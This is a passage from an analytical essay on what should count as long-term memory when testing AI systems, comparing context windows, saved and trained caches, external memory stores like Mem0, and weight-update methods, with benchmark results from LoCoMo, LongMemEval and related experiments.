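The argument for counting context as memory is that a system's behavior changes with its experience, which is what people usually mean by learning. A model translates Kalamang only after it has read the Kalamang book. The session also doesn't have to end. Ana can return to the same conversation for weeks, and with a large enough window, everything she said would still affect the answers.

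*AI-native Memory* (Shang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) takes the other side. It compares the context window to a computer's short-term memory and argues that even an unlimited window would leave the model to "work everything from the scratch" for each question. It also reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo did poorly when they had to find several facts in users' long histories and reason from them, and concludes that doing both at once was "nearly impossible". That conclusion has not held up well. The argument about working from scratch has held up better, but it is overstated because the model's earlier conclusions stay in the conversation and it can build on them.

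A stronger objection is that nothing in the context window outlasts the session. If long-term storage means keeping information beyond the present session, context fails by definition, however large the window is. That definition doesn't specify how long a session may last, but a session can continue over days only if something outside the model stores its text. When a user reopens last week's chat, the transcript comes from a company's server, which is an external store.

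Another objection is that counting context as memory would reward the same strength twice. Hendrycks and colleagues already give 2 points for textual working memory, 1 for reading long documents and 1 for answering questions about videos of up to three hours. A model that passed the storage tasks by rereading its context would earn more points for the same ability. The overlap is mostly limited to the document and video points, because the textual working-memory tasks use very short material, such as a list of four words. Hendrycks and colleagues also tolerate some overlap elsewhere. They gave visual working memory extra weight partly because other scales already cover some of the textual and auditory kinds, so they could have adjusted the weights here too.

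The objection still seems right to me in substance, even if it overstates the size of the problem. Reporting ten separate scores is useful only if the scores can vary independently, and a storage score that rises whenever long-document reading improves would be a poor measure of storage. A tester can account for context by reporting a same-session score next to the new-session one, with the number of tokens in between. The same-session score would measure how much a system can learn while the material is in its context window, and the new-session score would measure how much of that it keeps.

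### Saved and trained caches

The key-value cache makes this division harder to apply. Software can save the cache to disk after one session and load it at the start of the next. The model then behaves as if it had just read the old conversation, though nobody has sent the text again. Companies already reuse caches in this way to save money, and Anthropic notes that cached text still takes up room in the window. A saved cache holds only information from the transcript, in a form the model can use without rereading the text, so a tester who excludes a reloaded transcript should exclude a reloaded cache too.

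A trained cache is a harder case. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) replaced the cache for a long document with a much smaller, trained one. They had a model generate practice conversations about the document, then adjusted the numbers in the small cache until a model using it answered as it would with the whole document in its window. The model's weights did not change. The trained caches matched the full text's performance with about 39 times less memory. At that ratio, the 210 gigabytes for two days of reading would shrink to about 5.

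The numbers in a trained cache no longer correspond to any particular text, and they come from something like study. The same is true of the LoRA adapter that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest as a possible long-term memory. An adapter changes how the model processes every token, while a trained cache gives it something extra to attend to, but either could carry a phone number into a new session, so it would be odd to count one as memory and not the other. Yet a trained cache also does the same job as an ordinary saved cache, which does the same job as a transcript. Someone who counts the adapter as memory but not the transcript has to draw a line somewhere between them. The most plausible place is between the saved cache and the trained one, because training condenses the record instead of just keeping it.

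Even that distinction may not last long. *MSA* (2026) describes an experimental model that uses a routing step to pick out the relevant parts of a very large context and attends only to those. Its question-answering score fell by 8.8% as the context grew from 16,000 tokens to 100 million, while the score of the standard model it was built on had collapsed by the time the context reached 512,000 tokens. At 320,000 tokens a day, 100 million tokens is about ten months of non-stop reading. The test measured question answering over a large collection of text, which is easier than keeping track of changes in someone's life, but a window of that size would hold many times the text that fills any delay in the storage tasks. The routing step also does much the same job as a database search, but inside the model.

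## Should an external store or a product's memory feature count?

Nearly every assistant that remembers earlier sessions uses an external store to do so. This usually involves several programs and models, so a tester who credits the store credits all of them.

### Which part decides what to remember

Before a remark from last week can affect today's answer, a model or the scaffold has to choose it, write it down, update or delete the record when circumstances change, find it when it is relevant to a question, and insert it into the context window. Developers differ widely in which of these steps they assign to each.

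In Mem0, a widely used memory system, a language model handles the early steps. It reads each new piece of conversation, extracts facts and decides whether to add, update or delete a record or do nothing. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built RAW-RAG as a deliberately simple alternative in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* Its scaffold skips these steps and instead cuts every transcript into overlapping 256-token passages and keeps them all.

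| Step | Mem0 | RAW-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | A language model picks out facts | The scaffold keeps everything |
| Write | The language model words each fact | The scaffold copies the text |
| Update or delete | The language model decides | Nobody does |
| Search | The scaffold looks for records with similar meanings | One small model finds 128 passages, and another keeps the best 15 |
| Insert | The scaffold | The scaffold |

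The model that writes a store's notes can differ from the one that answers the questions. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues, November 2026) compared three memory systems and used GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, for all the stores' internal processing, whichever model answered the questions. The paper's score for GPT-5.5 with Mem0 therefore partly reflects GPT-4o-mini's performance.

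Claude's answering model chooses when to search past chats. Willison asked Claude to list its tools and found one that searches old conversations by content and another that fetches recent ones. OpenAI says only that "ChatGPT" decides which information is relevant, so an outsider cannot tell whether the answering model or another program makes that choice.

### What the products remember, and how to switch it off

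Besides saved memories and past chats, ChatGPT's memory can draw on custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, where these are available. Users can read a summary of what it may use and sometimes see a list of sources under an answer. OpenAI warns that both may be incomplete, so a tester cannot tell from the screen exactly what the model received.

Claude keeps a separate memory for each project. Outside projects, ordinary chats and Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer tasks, have shared one memory since 25 August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026). Anthropic says Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health by default, and never saves government ID numbers or financial account numbers, even on request. These privacy rules could lower its score on a memory test, however good its memory is. For example,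 one of Hendrycks and colleagues' storage tasks depends on a user's new weight, which Claude may well treat as health information and decline to save.

Gemini users can type facts into a settings page or ask the assistant to remember them during a chat. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Remember that I don't own a car" as an example. A broader feature, Personal Intelligence, draws on Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube history and saved data from Search and Maps. By late October 2026, Google listed a separate setting for a "Memory summary".

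All three companies let users turn memory off, and testers can use the same switches.

| Assistant | For one chat | For the whole account |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Start a temporary chat and choose "Unpersonalized" | Turn off Memory in settings |
| Claude | Turn off "Memory" in the "+" menu before the first message | Pause or reset memory, and turn off past-chat search separately |
| Gemini | Turn off Personal Intelligence in the Tools menu, where available | Turn off personal context in settings |

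Memory settings can mislead testers in several ways. A temporary ChatGPT chat can read existing memories but never creates any, so presenting a word list in one and asking for it the next day doesn't test whether the memory feature can store it. With memory switched off, ChatGPT still makes limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. Deletions also take time to go through, so a new account is a cleaner baseline than a recently cleared one.

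### Three memory systems against none

Waseem and colleagues gave models shopping tasks in which each of six purchases may depend on earlier ones. The model received one purchase at a time without the previous conversation, so only the store could supply its earlier choices. After each step the scaffold saved the question and answer, and before the next step it retrieved up to three records. Three models each attempted 40 tasks three times under four conditions (the memory systems Mem0, Hindsight and Acontext, and no memory), for a total of 1,440 runs. GPT-4o-mini graded each step from 0 to 1, and a step counted as completed if it scored at least 0.6. The table gives the average share of the six steps completed by each combination of model and condition.

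| Answering model | No memory | Mem0 | Hindsight | Acontext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.178 | 0.343 | 0.303 | 0.204 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.306 | 0.378 | 0.375 | 0.344 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.229 | 0.228 | 0.256 | 0.233 |
| Average | 0.238 | 0.316 | 0.311 | 0.261 |

Mem0 added 0.079 on average, or about half a step out of six, which is a real but modest gain. Only 3 of the 120 pairings of a model and a task finished the whole task at least once in three attempts with Mem0 or Hindsight, and none did with Acontext or no memory.

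The benefit depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 came last without a store and second with Mem0, while Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no reliable gain with any of the three systems. Two results need caution. In every run that paired GPT-5.5 with Hindsight, the scaffold fell back at least once on its own simple word-matching search. Waseem and colleagues also call Acontext's small gain significant in their results (p = 0.0125) but not in their abstract.

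The study has no condition in which the model keeps the earlier conversation in its context window, although six questions and answers would easily fit. The results therefore show that a store works better than no memory, but not that it works better than rereading the conversation.

### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Two benchmarks dominate the published results for conversational memory. LoCoMo has ten long synthetic conversations and 1,986 questions about them, according to *ATANT v1.1* (2026). LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own chat history, which contains about 40 to 60 sessions in the usual version. Some questions require the system to find a single fact, and others require it to combine sessions, work out dates or detect that a fact has changed. The system should decline to answer 30 of the 500.

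Bao and colleagues compared RAW-RAG with a dozen memory systems on both benchmarks, and with seven of them on MEME, a newer benchmark in which facts change over time. They also tested models with the full history in the context window and, on MEME, with only the correct evidence. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark and answering model | Full history | Weakest store | RAW-RAG | Best other store | Correct evidence |
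|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, GPT-4.1-mini | 80.6 | 64.2 | 93.7 | 93.1 | – |
| LongMemEval, GPT-4.1-mini | 65.6 | 38.4 | 87.5 | 87.4 | – |
| MEME, GPT-4o-mini | 29.3 | 19.9 | 39.3 | 37.1 | 50.5 |
| MEME, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.2 | 18.8 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 85.5 |

In the first three rows, a good store beats the full history. A store can't contain more than the history it came from, so the advantage must come from giving the model less to read. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini are small, older models. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, the full history beat every store by at least 18 points. That is only one model on one benchmark, but it suggests that for histories that fit in the context window, stores may lose this advantage as models get better at reading long texts. The tables have no results for models given no history, so they don't show how many questions a model could answer by guessing.

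The best LongMemEval scores of 2026 are too close together to rank. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) examined a memory product that Chanhnourack's company develops. With Claude Opus 5 as the answering model, the product got 479 of the 500 questions right in one run and 475 in another. The accounting firm PwC had reported 478 for its system, Chronos. When the same judge model graded the answers from the 479 run a second time, it changed three verdicts.

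A rival claim of 481 correct answers came from a version of the benchmark that includes only the sessions containing the evidence, an average of 1.9 per question. This amounts to giving the system the correct evidence. The score is only two questions higher than the best full-size run, so searching 40 to 60 sessions no longer seems to lower the best systems' scores much, although the two scores come from different systems.

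LoCoMo has more serious faults. Of its 446 questions that a system should refuse to answer, 444 have an empty answer key. Many comparisons therefore leave out that category and use the other 1,540 questions. Some of the remaining keys are wrong. A human audit in *LazyMem* (2026) found errors in 19 of 314 questions, or 6%, and *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) cites a separate estimate of 6.4%. A system that answered everything correctly would score about 94%, and RAW-RAG already scores 93.7%. Developers also use different judges, and Mem0 instructs its judge to be generous, as *Synthius-Mem* (2026) notes.

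A memory product's name is not enough to identify what was tested, and headline figures often measure different things. MemPalace, an open-source store that became popular in April 2026, advertised 96.6% on LongMemEval. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) explains that this figure counted a search as successful if any of its top five results came from a correct session. Only about 67% of the final answers were correct. MemPalace's 100% on LoCoMo came from retrieving 50 items per question, which in effect returned the whole conversation, and its maintainers have since withdrawn the figure. Mem0's LongMemEval score rose from about 49% to 93.4% when its developers changed the method in April 2026, yet Bao and colleagues list it at 66.4%.

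### Where memories get lost

The system loses some information when it writes to its store. When Bao and colleagues replaced RAW-RAG's passages with facts extracted by a language model, its score on a broader memory benchmark fell from 48.3% to 28.7%. The biggest drop, from 47.7% to 15.4%, was on questions that require learning a task from examples in the history, probably because the exact form of the examples matters and a list of facts doesn't preserve it. Better search cannot recover information that the system didn't store. Given the best possible selection from everything in their stores, the two systems that keep original text came within about 4 points of the correct-evidence score on MEME, while those that store only rewritten notes fell well short of it.

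Stale facts did little harm to Mem0's accuracy on LoCoMo. Updates and deletions made up 4.4% of its 33,902 decisions, and fewer than half of those changed anything. When Bao and colleagues disabled both, leaving old and new facts side by side, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 69.4%. A capable model can often work out from the dates which fact is current, but weaker models struggle. When given the correct evidence for questions about deleted information, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 86% right and GPT-4o-mini got 39%.

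Missed retrieval is the larger problem. On the broader benchmark, the systems retrieved enough evidence to answer only 19% to 45% of the questions, but when they retrieved enough, the model answered 80% to 90% of those questions correctly. In one example from Chanhnourack's audit, a user asked "How many different doctors did I visit?", and the answer was spread over three of 45 sessions. Neither a search by meaning nor a keyword search found any of the three, and a simpler version of the system replied that the user's history contained no doctor visits. A wider search found them, and the model correctly counted three doctors.

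However, searching more widely can lower a system's score. *EvalMem* (2026) reports that systems miss fewer key facts as they fetch more candidates, but that the facts they find are surrounded by more noise. RAW-RAG lost 14.6 points when it passed 120 passages to the model instead of 15.

Models also misuse the memories they receive. *MemTrace* (2026) traced errors through several kinds of memory system and found that all of them sometimes answered wrongly after retrieving the right memories. Waseem and colleagues used a rough automatic measure of how many retrieved records the model used. Acontext retrieved about 15 records per task, and the model used 15% of them. Mem0 retrieved 11, and the model used 84% in the runs where the search returned anything. The opposite mistake is to apply a memory where it doesn't belong. *PersistBench* (2026) tests 18 models for this, including cases where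 a stored fact affects answers on an unrelated topic or leads the model to tell users what they want to hear.

The answering model makes a large difference even when the retrieved text is identical. Chanhnourack recorded 436 correct answers with DeepSeek V4 Pro, 471 with GLM-5.3 and up to 479 with Claude Opus 5. A small Nemotron model gave only 93, possibly because of a technical fault. The models also had different tools and some different instructions, so the gaps don't reflect skill alone.

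### A model trained to write memories

*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, shows that a model can learn to write good records. Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model solely to write records for three existing stores, Mem0, MemOS and Tencent's own Hy-Memory. The model first learned to imitate a larger one, then went through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high score.

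For each stretch of about ten conversational turns, the score was

*s* = *r* + 2*a* − 0.3*g*

The term *r* measures how well a separate answering model answers questions about that stretch using only the store. Some of the questions are traps about small talk that the writer should not have saved. The term *a* gives credit when a later question about several stretches draws on facts from this one. The term *g*, between 0 and 1, penalizes a store that grows too fast, since a writer could otherwise score well by saving everything. Eight attempts started from the same store, and the best resulting store carried over to the next stretch of the conversation. The answering model and the judge never changed, so only better writing to the store could raise the score.

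Fei and colleagues then tested the writer on fixed samples from six benchmarks, using the three training stores and EverMemOS, a store it had never worked with. The writer averaged 55.5%, compared with 47.7% for the model they started from and 54.6% for Claude Opus 5. On EverMemOS it scored 56.9%, against 51.0% for the starting model, so the skill carried over. It did much better there on travel planning and code, but its LongMemEval score fell from 81% to 76%, which could be chance with 100 questions.

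The store's design also mattered. With the same trained writer, the LongMemEval score was 73% in Mem0 and 89% in Hy-Memory, so crediting the result to the writer alone would ignore a 16-point difference.

### Who filled the store

A store can hold what a system has learned from its own sessions, or what engineers put there in advance. The simplest test is whether the record would be different if the session had gone differently. A note of Ana's sign-off passes this test, but a company manual does not. A raw transcript also passes, even though no model chose what to keep, so RAW-RAG's store counts as the system's own.

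Acontext started every task with two skill descriptions supplied by its server and retrieved them at the first step, before the scaffold had saved anything. The descriptions brought no measurable benefit at that step. But if they had contained useful shopping advice, they would have raised a score meant to measure what the system retained from earlier steps.

Commercial products mix their sources more. ChatGPT may find a phone number in the user's Gmail that nobody mentioned in a chat, but this is a mailbox search, not a memory of a conversation. Claude can import memories from another company's assistant, which come from sessions Claude took no part in. Neither ability shows that the product can store new information. A careful tester would disconnect other apps, start with an empty store and let information in only through the test sessions. Fei and colleagues had every writer start from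 an empty store for much the same reason.

Engineers can also build knowledge of a test into the scaffold. Chanhnourack discloses that developers used all 500 LongMemEval questions while building the system and revised general rules after examining particular failures. MemPalace's maintainers admitted that they had gained the last 0.6% of a perfect LongMemEval score by inspecting specific wrong answers. Preventing this requires questions that the developers have never seen, even if the store starts empty.

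### Whether to credit it

The most practical reason to count the store is that it is part of the product people use. If Ana's assistant still signs her email correctly a week later, she has no reason to care which component kept the note. Unlike a context window, a store also persists. Jia and colleagues compare external stores to the hippocampus, the part of the brain that quickly records new events and works as an index to them. No psychologist would exclude the hippocampus from a memory test. The comparison is loose, however, because in the theory they draw on, the neocortex slowly builds lasting knowledge, while saving a record in a database makes no comparable change to the model's weights.

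Using a store well also takes skill stored in the weights, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Fei and colleagues gained about eight points by training only the writer. But the skill may be spread across several models. The writer, the search models and the answering model each contribute, so the credit belongs to the whole combination, not to the model whose name is on the product.

One objection to counting an external store is that a system can look up a record without having learned anything. Zhou and colleagues, who favor external stores, give the example of a shopping list, which doesn't enlarge anyone's memory but replaces recall with the easier task of recognition. By itself, this is a weak objection to crediting a product, but it does mean that a high score with a store is no evidence that the model could perform well without one.

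A better version of the objection is that someone who has learned a fact can usually draw consequences from it, whereas a system with a store may have access only to what its search returns. MEME tests this with questions in which a change to one fact alters another through a rule stated elsewhere. Suppose Ana says she always goes to the gym on the day after her office day, and later moves her office day to Thursday. A search for "gym" may find the rule but miss the move. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered at most 9.2% of these questions correctly with any of the stores, compared with 48.2% with the full history and 82.3% with the correct evidence, so it can usually draw the consequence when it is given both facts.

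This is the strongest evidence against treating today's stores as a full substitute for learning, and it fits Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that retrieval is not integrated memory. But the test could find this weakness only because the stores were switched on. Counting a store the system filled itself, and including questions about consequences as well as facts, gives a more informative score than an automatic zero. The score should be reported with the names of the store and the models, because replacing any of them can change it by many points.

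## How well can models store new information in their weights?

Under the strictest boundary, a system earns points only if a session changes the model's weights and the change still affects its answers in a later session. No public assistant appears to learn from individual users in this way. Li (2026) notes in *User as Engram* that deployed assistants mostly keep personal facts in a memory file or a search index rather than in the weights. The evidence therefore comes from experiments, mostly on models much smaller than the leading ones.

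### Why learning one fact can damage others

To teach a model a sentence, a program measures how improbable the model found the actual words (the loss, ℓ) and moves each weight *w* a little in the direction that lowers it:

*w* ← *w* − *η* ∂ℓ/∂*w*

The learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. The same weights also produce everything else the model knows, so the step changes the loss on other texts too. For a text with loss ℓ′, the change is roughly

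Δℓ′ ≈ −*η* Σ (∂ℓ/∂*w*)(∂ℓ′/∂*w*),

with the sum running over all the weights. If the two texts pull their shared weights in the same direction, learning one helps with the other. If they pull in opposite directions, the sum is negative and the model gets worse at the other text. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting, and they have studied it since at least 1989.

Facts probably share many of their weights. Jia and colleagues describe a leading hypothesis that a model stores facts mainly in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention. Each layer compares its input with many learned patterns and adds up the outputs attached to the patterns that match. Several unrelated facts may use the same pattern, so a program that changes the pattern's output for one fact also changes it for the others.

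The traditional remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old training data in with the new. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) object in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that a model has to retrain on more and more text as it gains experience.

### Twenty facts in a row

Ordinary fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights, whereas LoRA trains a separate adapter that a developer can then merge into them. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to teach a model with 4 billion weights twenty invented facts one at a time, merging each adapter before training the next. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked the model new questions, such as how to make solid Zorvathine liquid, without putting the fact in the prompt.

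Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the training examples. When the program repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts at the end of the series. When it used 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, consequences, and questions with answers, the figure was 46%. A second set of invented facts gave 3% and 37%. The original model scored 91% with the fact in its prompt, but the grading was lenient and accepted a statement of the fact even if it didn't answer the question, so 46% and 91% are not strictly comparable.

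How well the model remembered a fact depended mostly on how it learned later facts. In a separate test, the model learned one fact and then ten others. Its accuracy on the first fact fell to 8% or 9% when the ten were repeated statements, however it had learned that fact, but stayed between 44% and 48% when they were varied examples. Repetition also changed the weights more, which may explain part of the lost accuracy. Forcing successive adapters to use separate directions made little difference.

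Training on many of the forgotten facts still had a measurable effect on the model. In 54 cases the model failed every question about a fact but typically kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to a sentence stating it. About two thirds of its answers in these cases gave the newest fact instead. A storage task can only detect what a system retrieves, so these facts would score zero.

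### Editing and rehearsal

Fact-editing methods try to change as little of the model as possible. ROME, a well-known example, picks a layer that seems to hold a fact and adds a small correction, so that the pattern representing the subject produces a new output. The correction also slightly changes the output for any similar pattern, and these side effects can add up after many edits. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) tested several editors on a long series of real factual updates. Retrieval did far better than all of them but required more computation per answer. Plain LoRA training with merging also beat the editors, without adding computation per answer.

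*Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result on a series of edits. The model is given the new information in its context window, where it writes and answers questions that someone might later ask about it. A copy of the model then trains to produce the same answers, and similar internal activity, without the information in context. Training changes only a small set of newly added weights. To protect earlier facts, the program keeps the old questions, has the current model answer them again before each update, and adds those answers to the training data.

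Zhang and colleagues measure how much of the benefit of having the text in context survives once the text is gone:

recovered share = (score after update − original score) / (score with text in context − original score)

If a model scored 10% without the text and 90% with it, an update that raised its score to 81% would have recovered 89% of the text's benefit. After 50 edits, made one at a time to a model with 14 billion weights, the better of the two variants had recovered 88.9%, slightly below the 91.3% it recovered when each fact was tested right after its own edit. It kept 99.8% of the model's performance on other material. ROME, the best of the older editors, recovered 28.5%.

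This is much better than O'Neill and colleagues' 46%, but the experiments differ in model size, grading and facts, and O'Neill and colleagues used no replay. The method also adds 0.74 million weights per edit, so 50 edits enlarge the model by about 0.3%, but 10,000 separate edits would enlarge it by more than half. The other variant recovered 80.6% and can merge its changes into the existing weights without enlarging the model.

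### Memory layers

Lin and colleagues changed the model's design instead. They replaced one feed-forward layer with a table of a million slots, of which each token uses only 128. A new fact can then go into a few slots while the rest stay as they were. The method still has to avoid slots that the model needs for general purposes, such as grammar, so it ranks each slot *i* by

(share of this batch's lookups that go to *i*) × log[(*B* + 1) / (*b*ᵢ + 1)],

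where *B* is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and *b*ᵢ is how many of those batches used the slot. With a sample of 1,000 batches, a slot that all of them used gets a score of zero. The program updates the 500 top-ranked slots, or 0.05% of the table.

They taught 1,000 trivia facts in sequence to models with about 1.3 billion weights and tracked their scores on a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Those scores fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the memory table, although the model with the table learned the new facts at least as well. They did not compare the method with retrieval, which they acknowledge is the natural way to handle facts today. They also had to train a model with the table built in from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such tables to models that are already trained and likewise reports little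 forgetting.

Li gives each user private rows in a table. The model converts the last few words it has read into row addresses, so a stored fact has no effect until its trigger phrase appears. On a model with 1.2 billion weights, an ordinary LoRA adapter for one user more than tripled the prediction loss on unrelated text, while the private rows left it practically unchanged. The damage from adapters was much harder to see in stronger models trained to follow instructions.

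### Learning from documents and during use

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own study material. The model reads a passage, lists its implications and trains on that list through a LoRA adapter. It then answers questions without the passage, and reinforcement learning favors the kinds of list that led to the best scores. A model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any of this training, 33.5% after training on the passage alone and 47.0% with SEAL. When it learned 200 passages in one run, it scored 43.8%. When the passages arrived one after another, accuracy on earlier ones gradually declined. Testing a single list during training took 30 to 45 seconds.

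Other systems skip the training step for each document. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) trains a second network that reads a document once and outputs an adapter for it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this approach recovered 95% of the benefit of context for single facts but only 24% for a batch of facts. *Internalizer* (2026) applies the idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights, using documents of up to 4,096 tokens. Given the correct preceding text, the adapted model predicted the next token correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 points better than without the adapter. The adapter therefore cut errors by about 60%, but the model was still far from exact recall. At 84.9% per token, it would get ten tokens in a row right about 19% of the time if its errors were independent, and the digits of a phone number are harder to guess than ordinary words.

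In test-time training, the model's weights change while it reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, let a model attend only to the most recent 8,000 tokens and updated some of its weights after every 1,000, using ordinary next-word prediction. They updated only feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network's blocks, and gave each of those blocks a second, fixed layer to protect older knowledge. With 3 billion weights, the model predicted text at least as well as one with full attention at 128,000 tokens and ran 2.7 times faster. But the weights reset for each new text, so the model would lose Ana's sign-off when the session ended. A developer could save the changed weights, but the experiment measures how well the model predicts text on average, which gives little idea of how much a later session could recall.

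*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a model as a set of learning processes nested inside one another. It reports promising results in continual learning for HOPE, a module that modifies itself as it runs.

### Which results would earn points

All of these methods except test-time training aim to keep information after a session ends, and the experiments test them without the source text in the context window. The table matches the storage tasks with the closest evidence, including an experiment in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) that used a separate LoRA adapter for each user.

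| Storage task | Closest experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A user's details and preferences | Deng: 50 synthetic users | 74% of questions about stated facts right |
| A new procedure | Zhang and colleagues: documentation for 15 software packages | 45% to 80% of the benefit of context recovered, depending on the model |
| The gist of a story | Zweiger and colleagues: short factual passages | 47% of questions right, from 33% |
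| An exact sequence | *Internalizer*: documents up to 4,096 tokens | 85% of next tokens right |
| Word lists, order of events, films, faces, voices, diagrams | None of these | – |

A laboratory system built on one of these methods would therefore probably earn some of the 10 points, most likely for preferences and perhaps for procedures. The number is hard to estimate because most of the tasks have no numerical pass mark. The experiments here used only text, even when Zhang and colleagues tested models that can process images, so the last row doesn't rule out that someone has taught a model a face through its weights.

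The delays were also very short. The 50 facts in Zhang and colleagues' longest series, together with their instructions, come to about 809 tokens, while two days of non-stop reading would come to about 640,000. None of these experiments taught a model a phone number, trained it on two days' worth of other material and then tested whether it could recall the number. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) still lists lifelong memory without full retraining among the field's central open problems.

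### Does knowledge in the weights generalize better?

The main reason to credit only the weights is that knowledge there can shape an answer without a search, and a search might miss something like Ana's sign-off. Lin and colleagues make a similar point about coding and reasoning, where it is often unclear what to search for. External stores also get worse with age, according to *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), because stale and low-quality entries crowd out useful ones.

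Some results support this. Deng compared the per-user adapters with retrieval from the same histories. The adapters were much better at imitating a person's writing, making each word of unseen text about 60% more probable on average, compared with 6% for retrieval. They also answered 74% of questions about facts in the history, compared with 35% for retrieval (Deng's introduction gives the adapter figure as 56%). In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a text game about household tasks, updated models beat the same model with written advice in its context. But the updated models had also trained on recordings of successful games, so they had more to learn from.

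The evidence against adapters is stronger. Deng asked about things the users had never mentioned, such as a peanut allergy. Retrieval correctly reported that the subject had not come up 99% of the time. The adapter did so 9% of the time, or 53% when given the same instruction to admit that a subject had not come up. A search that finds nothing relevant is a useful sign that the user never mentioned the subject, and an adapter doesn't provide that sign. The adapters' advantage in writing style disappeared on a second model. On real product ratings, they did worse than always guessing the most common rating, mainly because they stopped following the required answer format.

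Models don't reliably generalize from new facts in their weights either. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information in context or through fine-tuning and found that they could generalize more flexibly from context, with some exceptions. Li found that per-user adapters recalled facts almost perfectly but were poor at indirect questions about them. Private rows combined with one reasoning adapter shared by all users were 5.6 times as accurate on those questions. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) shows that a model can produce a newly learned fact when asked one way but fail when asked another.

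The better methods get around this partly by doing the generalizing beforehand. Cortex and SEAL both have the model work out questions or consequences while the text is in its context window, then train on the result. This explains only part of the benefit, because O'Neill and colleagues got most of it from varied restatements that included no worked consequences. Still, generalizing in context before training weakens the contrast between a model that has learned something and one that is reading it. The advantage of weights is clear for facts learned in original training, which may appear in thousands of forms, but is still mostly unrealized for a fact that a user mentions once.

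### Who runs the update?

Suppose a company retrains its model on the first of every month, using all its users' sessions, and Ana gives her sign-off on the 3rd. The model fails if a tester opens a new session on the 5th, but after the next retraining it may pass with every tool switched off. Nothing in Hendrycks and colleagues' testing note would disqualify it.

A model can be credited with learning although engineers' software updates its weights, as happened in every experiment above. Even in SEAL, where the model writes its own training material, Zweiger and colleagues' software trains the adapter. People don't deliberately run the process that settles their memories overnight, so requiring a model to update itself would be an odd standard.

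A better test is whether the record would be different if the session had gone differently, which is also the test that separates a system's own notes from a company manual. An automatic monthly training run passes this test. It fails if engineers look at which questions the model got wrong and write training examples to fix them, because the engineers are then doing the remembering. Most real training falls between these two cases, since people choose and filter the data.

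If a weights-only score credits the automatic training run, it also depends on an external store and a training program. Until the end of the month, Ana's instruction exists only as text on the company's servers, which are an external store. Zhang and colleagues' method also needs its list of old questions, although the model never sees the list when it answers a user. A tester should report the store and the training program, along with the time between updates. Retraining one shared model does little for personal preferences unless the context window identifies the user as Ana.

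### An adapter in a file

A company could avoid that problem by keeping a separate LoRA adapter for each user and loading Ana's when she logs in. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an adapter could serve as long-term memory, but researchers disagree about whether it counts as part of the weights. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) describes adapters as a way to personalize a model without modifying its weights, while Li describes them as changing the weights everywhere.

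Both descriptions are accurate. If *W* is a block of original weights, *BA* the adapter and *x* the input, then

(*W* + *BA*)*x* = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*).

A model with an adapter merged into its weights gives the same answers, apart from rounding, as an untouched model with the same adapter running alongside it from a separate file. Crediting only the merged version would make the score depend on how the company saves its files, so a tester who credits weights should credit both.

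The separate file does depend on the scaffold to pick the right adapter for each person. *Learning to Remember* (2026) argues that an adapter becomes memory only when combined with a policy for updating, combining or retrieving it. Li's private rows look even more like a database. They take up about 88 kilobytes per user and can be stored in a computer's ordinary memory, where the model finds them by address. Yet, like an adapter, they affect the answer without adding text to the context window.

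Doc-to-LoRA makes the "weights only" rule even harder to apply. A company could save Ana's conversations as plain text and convert them into a new adapter whenever she logs in. Her sign-off would then be in the model's weights while it writes her email, but in a text file between sessions. "Weights only" could refer to where information is stored between sessions, which would exclude this system, or to how information reaches the answer, which would allow it. The company could satisfy both versions by saving the adapter and deleting the text, and the model's answers would stay the same.

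## How much does the score change with the boundary?

A system that scores 0 out of 10 for storage on its weights alone would probably score between 4 and 10 with its full history in the context window or in a good external store. The range is wide because nobody appears to have run Hendrycks and colleagues' storage tasks under more than one boundary, so the estimates have to come from similar tests, nearly all of which use text.

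### One model with different memories

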